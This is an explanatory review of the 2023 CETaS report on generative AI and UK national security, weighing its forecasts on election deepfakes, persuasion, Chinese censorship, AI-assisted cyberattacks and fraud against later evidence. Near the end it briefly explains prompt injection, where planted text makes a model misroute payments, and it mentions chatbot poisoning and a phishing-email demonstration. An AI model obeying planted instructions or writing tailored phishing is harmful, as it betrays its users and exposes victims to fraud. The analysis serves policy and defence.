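# "The Rapid Rise of Generative AI": the 2023 CETaS report on national security threats and how its judgments have held up

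## What is the report, and how did it reach its judgments?

*The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (2023), by Ardi Janjeva, Alexander Harris and colleagues, is a research report on how generative AI could affect the United Kingdom's national security. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a user's request. The best-known example in 2023 was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a generative AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language.

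Janjeva and colleagues published the report on 15 December 2023 through the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). CETaS is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and aims to inform British security policy. The Institute's Defence and Security Programme supported the work and employed two of the five authors, Harris and Sarah Mercer. Janjeva worked at CETaS. Alexander Kasprzyk is a mathematician at the University of Nottingham, and Anna Gausen was a doctoral student at Imperial College London who studied social media recommendation algorithms. The report is meant for officials. Its recommendations fall under nine headings, from elections to biochemical weapons, and most name the body that should act, such as the Home Office or the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

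Six weeks earlier, on 1 and 2 November, the UK had hosted the AI Safety Summit, where China joined Western governments in signing a declaration on AI. Shortly before the summit, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor, the government had announced a new body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It published the institute's founding policy paper on the summit's second day. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and was set up to test advanced AI systems, carry out safety research and share information. It had no power to regulate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the new body partly on the ground that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The research group AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the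 UK AI Safety Institute transition*, saw AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

AISI's role was still undecided in December 2023, and Janjeva and colleagues hoped to shape it. They wanted AISI to test how people use a model and the social conditions around that use, as well as what the model can do. They also wanted a central register where departments could check each system's details before deciding whether to use it.

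### How the authors worked

The project began with four questions: what risks widespread use of generative AI brings, how to tell AI-generated media from human-made media, where in the AI supply chain safeguards would do the most good, and which domestic and international policies could address those risks.

Most of the evidence came from semi-structured interviews and focus groups, which the team held between June and September 2023 with 50 people from universities, civil society, government and industry (the executive summary gives "more than 50"). In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer follows a consistent line of questioning but can also explore each person's expertise. The team first chose people likely to know about the subject (purposive sampling), then found others through those early contacts (snowball sampling). They analysed their notes inductively, grouping what people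 had told them into themes that emerged from the notes.

In October 2023 CETaS added a closed half-day workshop on LLMs and terrorism, which supplied much of the material on radicalisation. The report also draws on a literature review and two technical case studies. In one, the researchers tried out a freely available program that searches the web and compiles a dossier on a named person.

The other case study used an existing research project, a simulated village called Willowbrook. Its inhabitants were agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction, and they ran on OpenAI's models. They produced believable daily timetables, served customers in the café and introduced themselves to strangers. But the simulation got simple facts wrong, such as having one agent work in the library and eat lunch in the café at the same time. When two agents talked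 about breakfast, the system stored a summary for each. In one summary they had agreed to have pancakes, and in the other they had already eaten them. Later events built on the confusion. Janjeva and colleagues concluded that, in the short to medium term, such systems would be better suited to assisting than to directing, which fits their wider view that generative AI was too unreliable for the highest-stakes security work. The village is a vivid demonstration, but they don't give an error rate for it or compare it with another method.

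"The Rapid Rise of Generative AI" admits one main weakness, which is that nobody on the team had dedicated legal expertise, so it covers the law less thoroughly than other subjects. It also has weaknesses it doesn't admit. The interviewees are anonymous, and a typical footnote reads "Interview with academic, 14 July 2023", so readers can't judge how much that academic knew or had at stake. The report seldom gives the number of interviewees who held a view, attributing it instead to "some" or "many" of them, and often to one. The 14 July interview is the only source cited for one of the report's most important claims, that the practical difficulty of handling pathogens limits what a chatbot can do for an unskilled attacker. Snowball sampling also risks narrowing the range of views, since people tend to recommend others in their own circle.

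The judgments are therefore informed opinion, though they may still be right. They were gathered in the summer of 2023 from people who knew GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the first experimental agents. "The Rapid Rise of Generative AI" is fairly open about how little anyone had measured. It reports that most interviewees thought there was too little evidence to say whether hostile states or lone individuals would pose the greater danger with generative AI.

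### Three kinds of attack

Janjeva and colleagues sorted the malicious uses by what they endanger. They borrowed this scheme from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues.

- **Political security** covers surveillance, persuasion and deception. An example is a fake video of a politician giving a speech, backed up by fake press photographs and news articles about the event.
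- **Digital security** covers cyberattacks and the exploitation of weaknesses in software or in people. A fraudster might clone the voice of a relative and telephone the victim in apparent distress.
- **Physical security** covers attacks in the material world. Someone planning violence might use a chatbot to collect information about a weapon that is public but hard to find.

Some topics fit their categories loosely. By physical security, Brundage and colleagues meant attacks on or through physical systems, whereas the CETaS chapter on it covers weapon instructions and radicalisation. Radicalisation is a form of persuasion, so it could as easily come under political security. Child sexual abuse imagery comes under digital security because of how offenders make and share it, though the harm reaches well beyond computers. The categories organise the report, but little of its argument depends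 on them.

### Old threats, made larger

Much of the report depends on two general claims. The first is that generative AI mostly amplifies existing threats and seldom creates new ones. Fraud, disinformation and child abuse imagery are older than ChatGPT. On this view, the technology increases their speed and scale and reduces the skill they require, so the harm can reach more of the population. The authors hoped this view would calm talk of "unprecedented" dangers and direct attention to where AI makes the most difference.

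"The Rapid Rise of Generative AI" bases its reasoning partly on the consequences of mistakes. If an LLM writes a bad piece of malicious code, the attacker loses little and can try again. If a security agency relies on a mistaken answer, the result may be a serious breach. An unreliable tool is therefore more useful to attackers than to defenders. The report allows one large exception to the amplification claim. AI might eventually enable kinds of cyberattack that even the best human hackers had never thought of, which the report calls the most significant concern in the longer run.

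Others reached the same view at about the same time. *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, a House of Lords committee report published in February 2024, said the most immediate danger was that existing malicious activities would become easier. The UK government had written much the same in October 2023. This agreement gives the view some support, but the three findings were not independent, because the Lords committee cited the government's assessment and took written evidence from the Alan Turing Institute.

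The claim is also vague, because Janjeva and colleagues do not specify how much amplification would amount to a new threat. A criminal who sends a thousand tailored messages instead of ten is committing an old crime, but the police may need new methods to deal with him. Almost any increase can count as amplification, so the claim is hard to refute unless someone asks how large the increase was.

### Harm without malice

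The second general claim is that unintentional harm deserves as much attention as deliberate attacks. The authors call the cause of such harm "improper adoption", meaning the misguided acquisition or use of AI. It might happen in critical infrastructure, public services, companies or homes, and they suspect that fear of missing out will drive much of it. Their examples include AI-written foraging guides that misidentified poisonous mushrooms and a pre-AI case, the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system.

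The argument depends on who has the technology. When only a few people could get the most sophisticated weapons and tools, security agencies learned to watch for adversaries. Now that almost anyone can use a leading model, they also have to consider well-meaning users who trust it too much. One interviewee with experience as a developer expected the most catastrophic long-run risks to come from accidents.

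The trade publications Tech Monitor and UKAuthority opened their articles on the report, in December 2023 and January 2024 respectively, with unintended harm. Both wrote that "most" of the experts consulted thought such harm was getting too little attention, but the report says that "many" interviewees considered incidental risks a greater threat than adversaries and lone actors. No count was published, so it is impossible to tell how large a share that was.

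### The government's forecast

The closest counterpart to the CETaS report is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023. It covers the same three domains, makes the same amplification claim, and includes careless use as one of six leading risks. It also drew on intelligence assessments, a source CETaS had no equivalent for. However, it doesn't show which source supports which judgment, whereas the CETaS footnotes do, though anonymously.

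The two differ more in how they handle time and probability. The government looked ahead about 18 months, to 2025, and used a fixed scale of likelihood, on which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%. It also ranked the domains, judging that digital risks would be the most likely and most damaging up to 2025, with political risks catching up. Janjeva and colleagues give no common time horizon, likelihood scale or overall ranking of the three domains.

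| Subject | Janjeva and colleagues | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI helps less skilled attackers; wholly new attacks are a worry "in the longer run" | Full automation of hacking is "unlikely" by 2025 |
| Disinformation | AI "could be a force multiplier", with the 2024 elections in view | Political risks become as significant as digital ones by 2025 |
| Terrorism | Current AI is unlikely to replace the human side of radicalisation "soon" | Reliance on physical supplies will "almost certainly" still impede sophisticated attacks to 2025 |
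| Weapons | Information is easier to find, but laboratory work remains a large obstacle; no date | Practical barriers persist, but they have been falling and AI could speed this up |

The government's method also has gaps. Many of its sentences use "could" or "has the potential to", which are not on the scale. A single forecast is also hard to judge, even when it comes with a percentage. If something given a 30% chance happens, the forecaster may still have been right, because such events should happen about three times in ten. The scale is useful only over many forecasts, when someone can compare the stated chances with how often the events occurred.

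The CETaS report's judgments are mostly vague about timing. Fraudsters "may soon" use agents to automate their work, and terrorist use is a "medium-to-long-term risk". The firmest dates are those of the 2024 elections, which came from the electoral calendar. *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), published the following summer and sharing three authors with the report, tried to forecast "inflection points" at which the risks from malicious code, radicalisation and weapon instruction could rise sharply. The Lords committee complained in 2024 that the UK had no publicly agreed framework for assessing AI risks, which made it difficult to judge their size.

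### How to check a judgment with no date

The report did not give probabilities, so it would be unfair to grade it as if it had. It would also be unfair to accept every claim that something "could" happen without checking it. We can check most of its judgments because they have the same two parts: generative AI will help people do something harmful, and something else will hold them back. This lets us ask three questions about each one.

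1. **Was the direction right?** The threat should have grown, and AI should have had a part in the growth. How much it grew matters as well, given how easily the amplification claim absorbs any increase.
2. **Was the limiting factor right?** The thing that the authors expected to hold people back should be what did so.
3. **Was any implied timing right?** By December 2026 three years have passed, which is long enough for anything due "soon" to have arrived. If something that the authors placed in the longer run has already happened, they were too slow.

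The second question needs separate treatment because a forecast can come true for the wrong reason. "The Rapid Rise of Generative AI" presents laboratory skill as the obstacle to making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. If nobody has made one this way, the reason could be a lack of that skill, but it could also be that AI companies blocked the dangerous answers or that hardly anyone tried. To tell these explanations apart, we need evidence about the obstacle itself, such as tests of what novices can do in a laboratory with an AI system's help.

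## Has generative AI damaged elections and political life?

Disinformation, or false information spread on purpose, came up more often than any other risk in the CETaS interviews. Janjeva and colleagues reported particular nervousness about the 2024 elections in the UK, the US, India and the European Union.

"The Rapid Rise of Generative AI" predicted that fake text, images, audio and video would have more effect together than any one of them would alone. It also predicted that persuasion would become more personal, because propagandists could use polling or social media data to write separately for each small group of voters. Finally, it warned that a fake released just before a vote might not leave fact-checkers enough time to identify it and publish a rebuttal.

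Before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, clips with AI-generated voices of politicians spread on social media and messaging apps. In the best-known clip, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. The clip appeared two days before polling, and his party came second, though nobody has shown that it lost because of the recording. In October, a fake recording of Keir Starmer, leader of Britain's Labour Party, circulated widely on the first day of the party's conference. Both recordings were deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that show people saying or doing what they did not. The Starmer recording appeared nine months before the general election, which Labour won, so we can learn little from it about last-minute attacks.

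The report also gave reasons for doubt. One interviewee from government said that a state doesn't need generative AI to run a disinformation campaign, because the hard part is having the accounts, pages and contacts to get a message to the right people. Campaigns also tend to repeat a few fixed stories, so using AI to invent hundreds of new ones adds little, although it can also write many versions of the old ones. The people who shut such campaigns down mostly look at behaviour, such as suspicious links between accounts, which better prose does not hide.

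Both sides accept that AI makes content cheaper. They differ on whether a shortage of content was ever what held propagandists back.

### The three-layer test

"The Rapid Rise of Generative AI" called for broader testing by AISI, following a framework by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. The framework covers what a model can produce (the capability layer), what happens when people use it or see its output (the human interaction layer), and the society around them (the systemic layer). The report used political disinformation as its worked example.

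| Question | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone make the content? | Variations on an old story; new stories | | |
| Will people believe it? | Realism; personalisation | Deception; persuasion | Trust in traditional media |
| Can production grow? | | How much human help the model needs | Public access to models; how open an election is to interference |
| How far will it reach? | | | Amount of AI-made content in circulation |

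If the threat is a flood of memes denying climate change, a tester at the capability layer asks the model for a set number of them and checks how many are usable. At the next layer, the tester shows the memes to people and measures whether their opinions change. The tester also records how often a human has to improve the output, since a model that needs constant help can't produce propaganda at scale. At the systemic layer, the tester estimates how much similar material is already circulating and how close the election is likely to be. A model could do very well on the first test and still pose little danger if nobody sees the memes or is persuaded by them.

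The paper proposes these tests but does not apply them, and it gives no rule for combining their results. A strong score at one layer and a weak one at another therefore can't be turned into an overall level of risk. The framework is still useful for sorting the later evidence, because most alarming demonstrations concern the first layer, while an election result depends on all three.

### Counting fakes in 2024

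CETaS followed its forecast with several election studies led by its researcher Sam Stockwell. He had commented on drafts of the 2023 report, so the studies are not a fully independent check on the forecast.

The first study came out in May 2024. According to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024), it covered 112 national elections and found AI-enabled interference in 19 of them, or 17%. The true share could well have been higher, because the 112 included elections due later in 2024, where interference might not yet have begun.

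In its second study, CETaS counted the AI fakes that went viral during the European elections of June and July 2024. It confirmed 16 in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*, and judged that the fakes had not meaningfully changed any of the results.

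In The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, CETaS reported that most of the viral fakes in the British campaign came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. Foreign operations relied more on an older method, using automated accounts to post thousands of comments and make a position look popular. However, CopyCop, a network with Russian links, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a pro-Kremlin slant, and its operators left some of their instructions to the chatbot in the published articles. The articles attracted little engagement until Russian media influencers shared some of them with tens of thousands of users. This fits the sceptical interviewee's view, because CopyCop had plenty of articles but relied on other people's audiences to get them read.

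The US presidential race saw far more viral AI disinformation than earlier votes in 2024, though still a moderate amount, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a law firm's summary of CETaS's November 2024 report. CETaS also traced how three prominent deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts sharing a fake parody of Kamala Harris all belonged to well-known right-leaning Americans, and its spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. For another fake, which showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the top ten included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation. These four labelled the video as fake but still helped spread it.

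Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, gave MPs two main reasons for the lack of effect on election results. AI fakes were few compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and most people who watched them already agreed with the message. Outside CETaS, Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, likewise found AI disinformation rarer and less effective than most people had expected. They noted that the year's prominent fakes in the US and Taiwan had been quickly exposed.

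A count of viral fakes, though, misses anything that spreads in private messages or reaches only a small audience, which is how personalised propaganda would work. It also misses fakes that nobody recognised. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* separates the effort behind a campaign from people's exposure to it and from its effect on them, and a viral count measures only exposure. "No measurable effect" therefore means that researchers using weak methods found no sign of an effect. They could have missed a small one in a close constituency.

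A random sample would give a better estimate of exposure. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in four EU countries. Professional fact-checkers then examined a random sample of 500 posts per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected. This design can estimate what share of the content people see is AI-made misinformation, but it can't show whether that misinformation changed anyone's vote.

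### Damage that results do not show

The 2023 report suggested that the loss of trust in genuine evidence could matter as much as belief in false evidence. This part of its judgment has held up well, as two cases that involved no deepfake show. In the UK election, people accused a real Reform UK candidate of being AI-generated because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. In the US, some claimed that President Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was fake, citing the colour of his skin.

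Public alarm may add to this suspicion. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI-made fake content. Stockwell warned MPs that exaggerated talk of AI threats was making it easier for conspiracy theories to spread.

Generative AI also harmed individuals. Deepfake pornography targeted female British politicians, several of whom described their distress, and Stockwell feared that more cases would deter women from standing for election. The 2023 report's chapter on elections focused on the deception of voters and paid little attention to such abuse.

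### Closer to the vote: Ireland in 2025

Ireland's presidential election came close to testing the fear of a last-minute fake. On the Tuesday night before Friday's vote, a video appeared that imitated the public broadcaster RTÉ's evening news, with a fake version of a real newsreader announcing that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. In *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation*, Culloty (2025) called it the most sophisticated fake of the campaign.

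People watched the fake video more than 30,000 times before its removal, according to Out-Law's *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*. But RTÉ's own news programme was discussing the fake by the following evening. Connolly won in a landslide, and turnout was 45.8%, up 1.9 percentage points on 2018, according to International IDEA. The rebuttal took about a day, and the video had appeared nearly three days before the vote. The same video on the morning of the vote, in a tight race, would have been a harder test. Connolly's lead was also so large that the outcome can't show whether the video cost her a modest number of votes.

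During the Dutch election that month, a Facebook page published AI images of Frans Timmermans, leader of the Labour-Green alliance, in handcuffs. Mondo Internazionale's *When Artificial Intelligence Enters the Voting Booth* links the page to two members of parliament from the far-right Freedom Party. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, lists such behaviour by parties among the year's new problems, along with financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and the "poisoning" of chatbots, in which someone plants false material in the data that chatbots draw on. Poisoning matters for the argument about distribution because a propagandist who succeeds can reach a chatbot's existing users without having to find an audience.

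### Campaigns buy in: the US in 2026

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI-made political material had become an ordinary campaign expense. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads. Ten days later, Greenwood (2026) reported that spending had reached at least $137 million and that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads. Deck (2026) gave a final figure of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. That ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, which is the main reason it is so large.

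Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to Deck. One common use of AI was to show opponents beside divisive Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure that they used AI, which Franz and Ridout blame on a patchwork of state laws.

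The 2023 report was right about the direction, and the growth is large. But its discussion of the threat centred on covert and often foreign operations, whereas domestic campaigns paid for these ads openly and bought their distribution, as they always have. The $187 million is what they spent to show the ads to voters, and it doesn't measure whether the ads worked.

### Chatbots that argue

There was little evidence on AI persuasion in 2023. Janjeva and colleagues cited a Stanford experiment in which people became more supportive of policies such as a carbon tax after reading AI-written text. Two much larger sets of experiments appeared in December 2025, and in both, participants conversed with AI.

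*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults conversed with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at AISI. The most persuasive set-up shifted agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%. Models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which counts against the 2023 report's treatment of personalisation as a main source of danger.

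*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for real candidates before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was around 10 points. Here too, the models relied mostly on facts and evidence, some of it wrong.

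These are large effects for political persuasion, but they apply to people who agreed to a conversation and stayed for it. Outside a study, few voters will choose to argue with the other side's chatbot. If a chatbot shifted its users by 4 points and 2% of the electorate used it, the average shift across all voters would be 0.08 points, before any of the effect faded or the opposing campaign responded with its own chatbot. A one-point shift on an attitude scale also doesn't mean a one-point shift in votes, since most people who warm slightly to a candidate still vote for someone else. The experiments are strong evidence of persuasion at the human interaction layer, but reach remains the obstacle, as the sceptics said it would. Ordinary chatbots could remove that obstacle if large numbers of people asked them about politics and the answers leaned one way.

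### Rules for parties, and marks for content

The report's main election recommendation was that the Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, work with the communications regulator Ofcom on new rules specifying which uses of generative AI parties must register with the Commission. Ofcom would also run a public education campaign about how easily people can fake a politician.

The rules meant for the July election did not arrive in time. In *Ticking Time Bomb*, Stockwell and Babuta (2024) were still urging both regulators to act beforehand, and Stockwell told The Independent that there was "no clear guidance" on preventing AI-made electoral falsehoods. After the election, Stockwell (2025) called in *Lessons Learned* for fuller Electoral Commission guidance for parties and a new Ofcom code on disinformation.

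The recommendation may have gone to the wrong bodies. Parliament makes electoral law, and Stockwell told MPs there were doubts about whether either regulator had the powers or resources to deal with serious AI threats. The Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to carry an imprint, a label identifying it as election material, but parties need not say when they have used AI to alter an image. Stockwell wanted the government to amend the Act so that edited adverts carried a record of who had changed them and how. The fact-checking charity Full Fact still described domestic political deepfakes as a gap in the law in a later briefing on a new Elections Bill. For the Scottish and Welsh elections of May 2026, the Electoral Commission worked with the Home Office on a pilot scheme to detect deepfakes. The scheme could help expose deepfakes after their release, but it does not require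 parties to declare the ones they produce.

Janjeva and colleagues were cautious about watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-made content so that software can recognise it later. They expected it to catch careless deception but not determined deceivers. Paraphrasing removes a watermark from text, and researchers at the University of Maryland had shown that people could also strip watermarks from AI images and add them to genuine ones, making real photographs register as fake.

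That was a sound judgment. Google said in May 2025 that it had watermarked more than 10 billion pieces of content with its SynthID system, so the technique has spread widely. But when OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app that autumn with a visible mark on each clip, tools to remove it appeared within days, 404 Media reported. Hidden signals are harder to remove, but they help voters only if platforms look for them and display the result, and propagandists can choose models that don't add them.

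### Chinese models and the control of history

The report's other political judgment, on authoritarian influence, was that generative AI would help spread technology built to Chinese standards and help the Chinese Communist Party enforce a single version of history. One interviewee argued that the party could control AI models more easily than folk songs and stories. The evidence on censorship supports the report. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models and found that the Chinese ones refused far more often. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. The Center belongs to a rival government, but its findings are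 consistent with the academic study.

The interviewees were less reliable on how far China was behind. One put the gap at about a year and thought China could close it, while another said Chinese language models were not comparable with American or British ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, whose scores in mathematics and coding were close to those of a model OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download, run and alter it. The American evaluators reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between that January and September. The 2023 report had expected Chinese technology to spread partly through the "Digital Silk Road", China's programme of digital investment abroad, but open-weight models can spread without it. Releasing models this way also gives Beijing less control over them. Within weeks the American company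 Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer questions it had refused. The censorship therefore remains only where users leave it in place, and no study has yet measured whether foreign users of these models come to see Chinese history differently.

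## Has generative AI made cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse imagery worse?

Propaganda has to reach and persuade a large audience, which AI does not supply. But a hacker needs only one way into a network, and a fraudster needs only one person to believe a message. Because AI makes attacks and scams easier to produce, it should matter more in digital crime than it did in elections.

### Help for less skilled attackers

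Janjeva and colleagues expected generative AI to reduce the specialist knowledge needed for a cyberattack. They thought someone with modest skills could try a technique and use a model to improve it step by step. In a footnote, they recorded doubts about whether models could write working attack code, and noted that attackers would have to spend time correcting it. The NCSC was more definite in January 2024, when it forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

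The most direct evidence about unskilled attackers comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their models. In August 2025 the American company Anthropic described a UK-based seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller seemed unable to build the harder parts without Anthropic's model, Claude. This matches what the 2023 report predicted, but it is only one case, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

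Generative AI has also helped skilled attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the group had to check it, but these errors did not stop the campaign. This supports the CETaS report's argument that attackers can tolerate an unreliable tool.

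AISI's tests suggest how much skill a model can now replace. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. In 2023 the government forecast that full automation of hacking was "unlikely" by 2025, which therefore looks right, but only by a few months.

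AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. Safeguards offer less protection with open-weight models because the developer cannot supervise or recall downloaded copies. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, says that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. It estimates that renting the hardware for a leading open-weight model costs £31,000–34,000 a month. An organised gang could afford that and a lone beginner probably could not, but hosting companies also sell access to the same models.

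### More attacks, new flaws and new methods

Whether AI has enabled new kinds of attack depends on what counts as new. Attackers might use it to target more poorly secured systems, find an unknown flaw in a particular program, or invent a method that security experts had thought impossible. Only the third matches the wholly new attacks that Janjeva and colleagues feared most.

The evidence that known kinds of attack have increased is strong but recent. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had taken agent software that security professionals use to test defences and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited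 no new weaknesses, and their activity is noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC thought that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The agency's annual statistics cannot show the size of the "marked rise", because they cover the year to August 2026, which ended just before the rise began. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. The previous review had counted 204 such incidents, but in April 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, called the number "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances*. A fall from 204 to 80 is hard to reconcile with that description, so the two counts do not show a trend. The statistics are more useful on methods, showing that 88% of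 incidents at large organisations started in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

AI has also helped people find new flaws. In May 2026 Google described criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it. Google was highly confident that they had developed the exploit with AI's help, according to RUSI. Then in late October, AI-assisted research uncovered two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports those flaws, but also the NCSC's view that attackers are more likely to use AI to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities.

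Both can be true, because defenders are also searching for flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Finding a flaw helps defenders if they install the fix before an attacker uses it, but many organisations are slow to install fixes or run systems too old to receive them. In *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI tools on known weaknesses in ageing technology by 2028, The Record reported.

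The nearest thing to a new method comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. Three of the papers support the security of some of these codes. The fourth presents a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

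The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to codes that resist quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards. The same week, US officials urged organisations to move faster because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed those discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers. Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the discoveries are or whether AI contributed to them.

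AI has therefore found a new method of attack within three years, sooner than "the longer run" suggests. But an AI company found and published it, and using it would take a powerful quantum computer. The attacks that the NCSC has described in 2026 all use already known methods.

Prompt injection is another new kind of attack, and it targets AI itself. An attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The CETaS report described this in 2023, giving the example of a financial system that pays money into the wrong account. In December 2025 the NCSC warned that developers may never eliminate the problem, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. The report discussed prompt injection separately from the question of wholly new attacks, although prompt injection is a better example of one than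 anything criminals have done with AI's help.

On cybersecurity, the CETaS report recommended that the NCSC and the Cabinet Office issue guidance on how officials should use generative AI, and the government published a framework for this in January 2024. The report's cybersecurity recommendations did not mention outdated and unrepaired systems, which the NCSC now treats as the main weakness. The government has since begun using AI to look for such weaknesses, and one pilot project found "hundreds of potential security issues" in its own networks, according to Martin. The NCSC's annual review argues that defenders keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defences are not yet mature.

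### Fraud: quality and quantity

Janjeva and colleagues found the clearest agreement on fraud. Fraudsters have traditionally had to choose between sending a crude message to a huge number of people, nearly all of whom would ignore it, and studying one person to write something convincing. The researchers expected generative AI to remove this choice by making it easy to produce tailored messages in large numbers.

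As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a generic message fools one person in 10,000, while a tailored one fools one in 20 but takes an hour to prepare. In 100 hours, a fraudster could fool five people with tailored messages, or ten by sending 100,000 generic ones. If software cuts the preparation to one minute, the fraudster could send 6,000 tailored messages in the same time and fool 300 people.

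The report's case study of a dossier-writing agent showed the mechanism on a small scale. The agent searched the web for basic facts such as age and employment, used them to write more detailed questions, and searched again. The user could then ask questions about the dossier in plain language, without coding skills. The agent detected some failed searches and changed its approach, but it could not detect that a celebrity's follower count was years out of date.

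As a demonstration, the team asked the agent for a phishing email to Alan Turing. The agent wrote as a Cambridge professor who needed help with wartime codebreaking, and offered "Sir Charles Babbage", who died in 1871, as a referee. The team called the system "simple and effective" without commenting on the mistake, and did not measure how often such messages would work.

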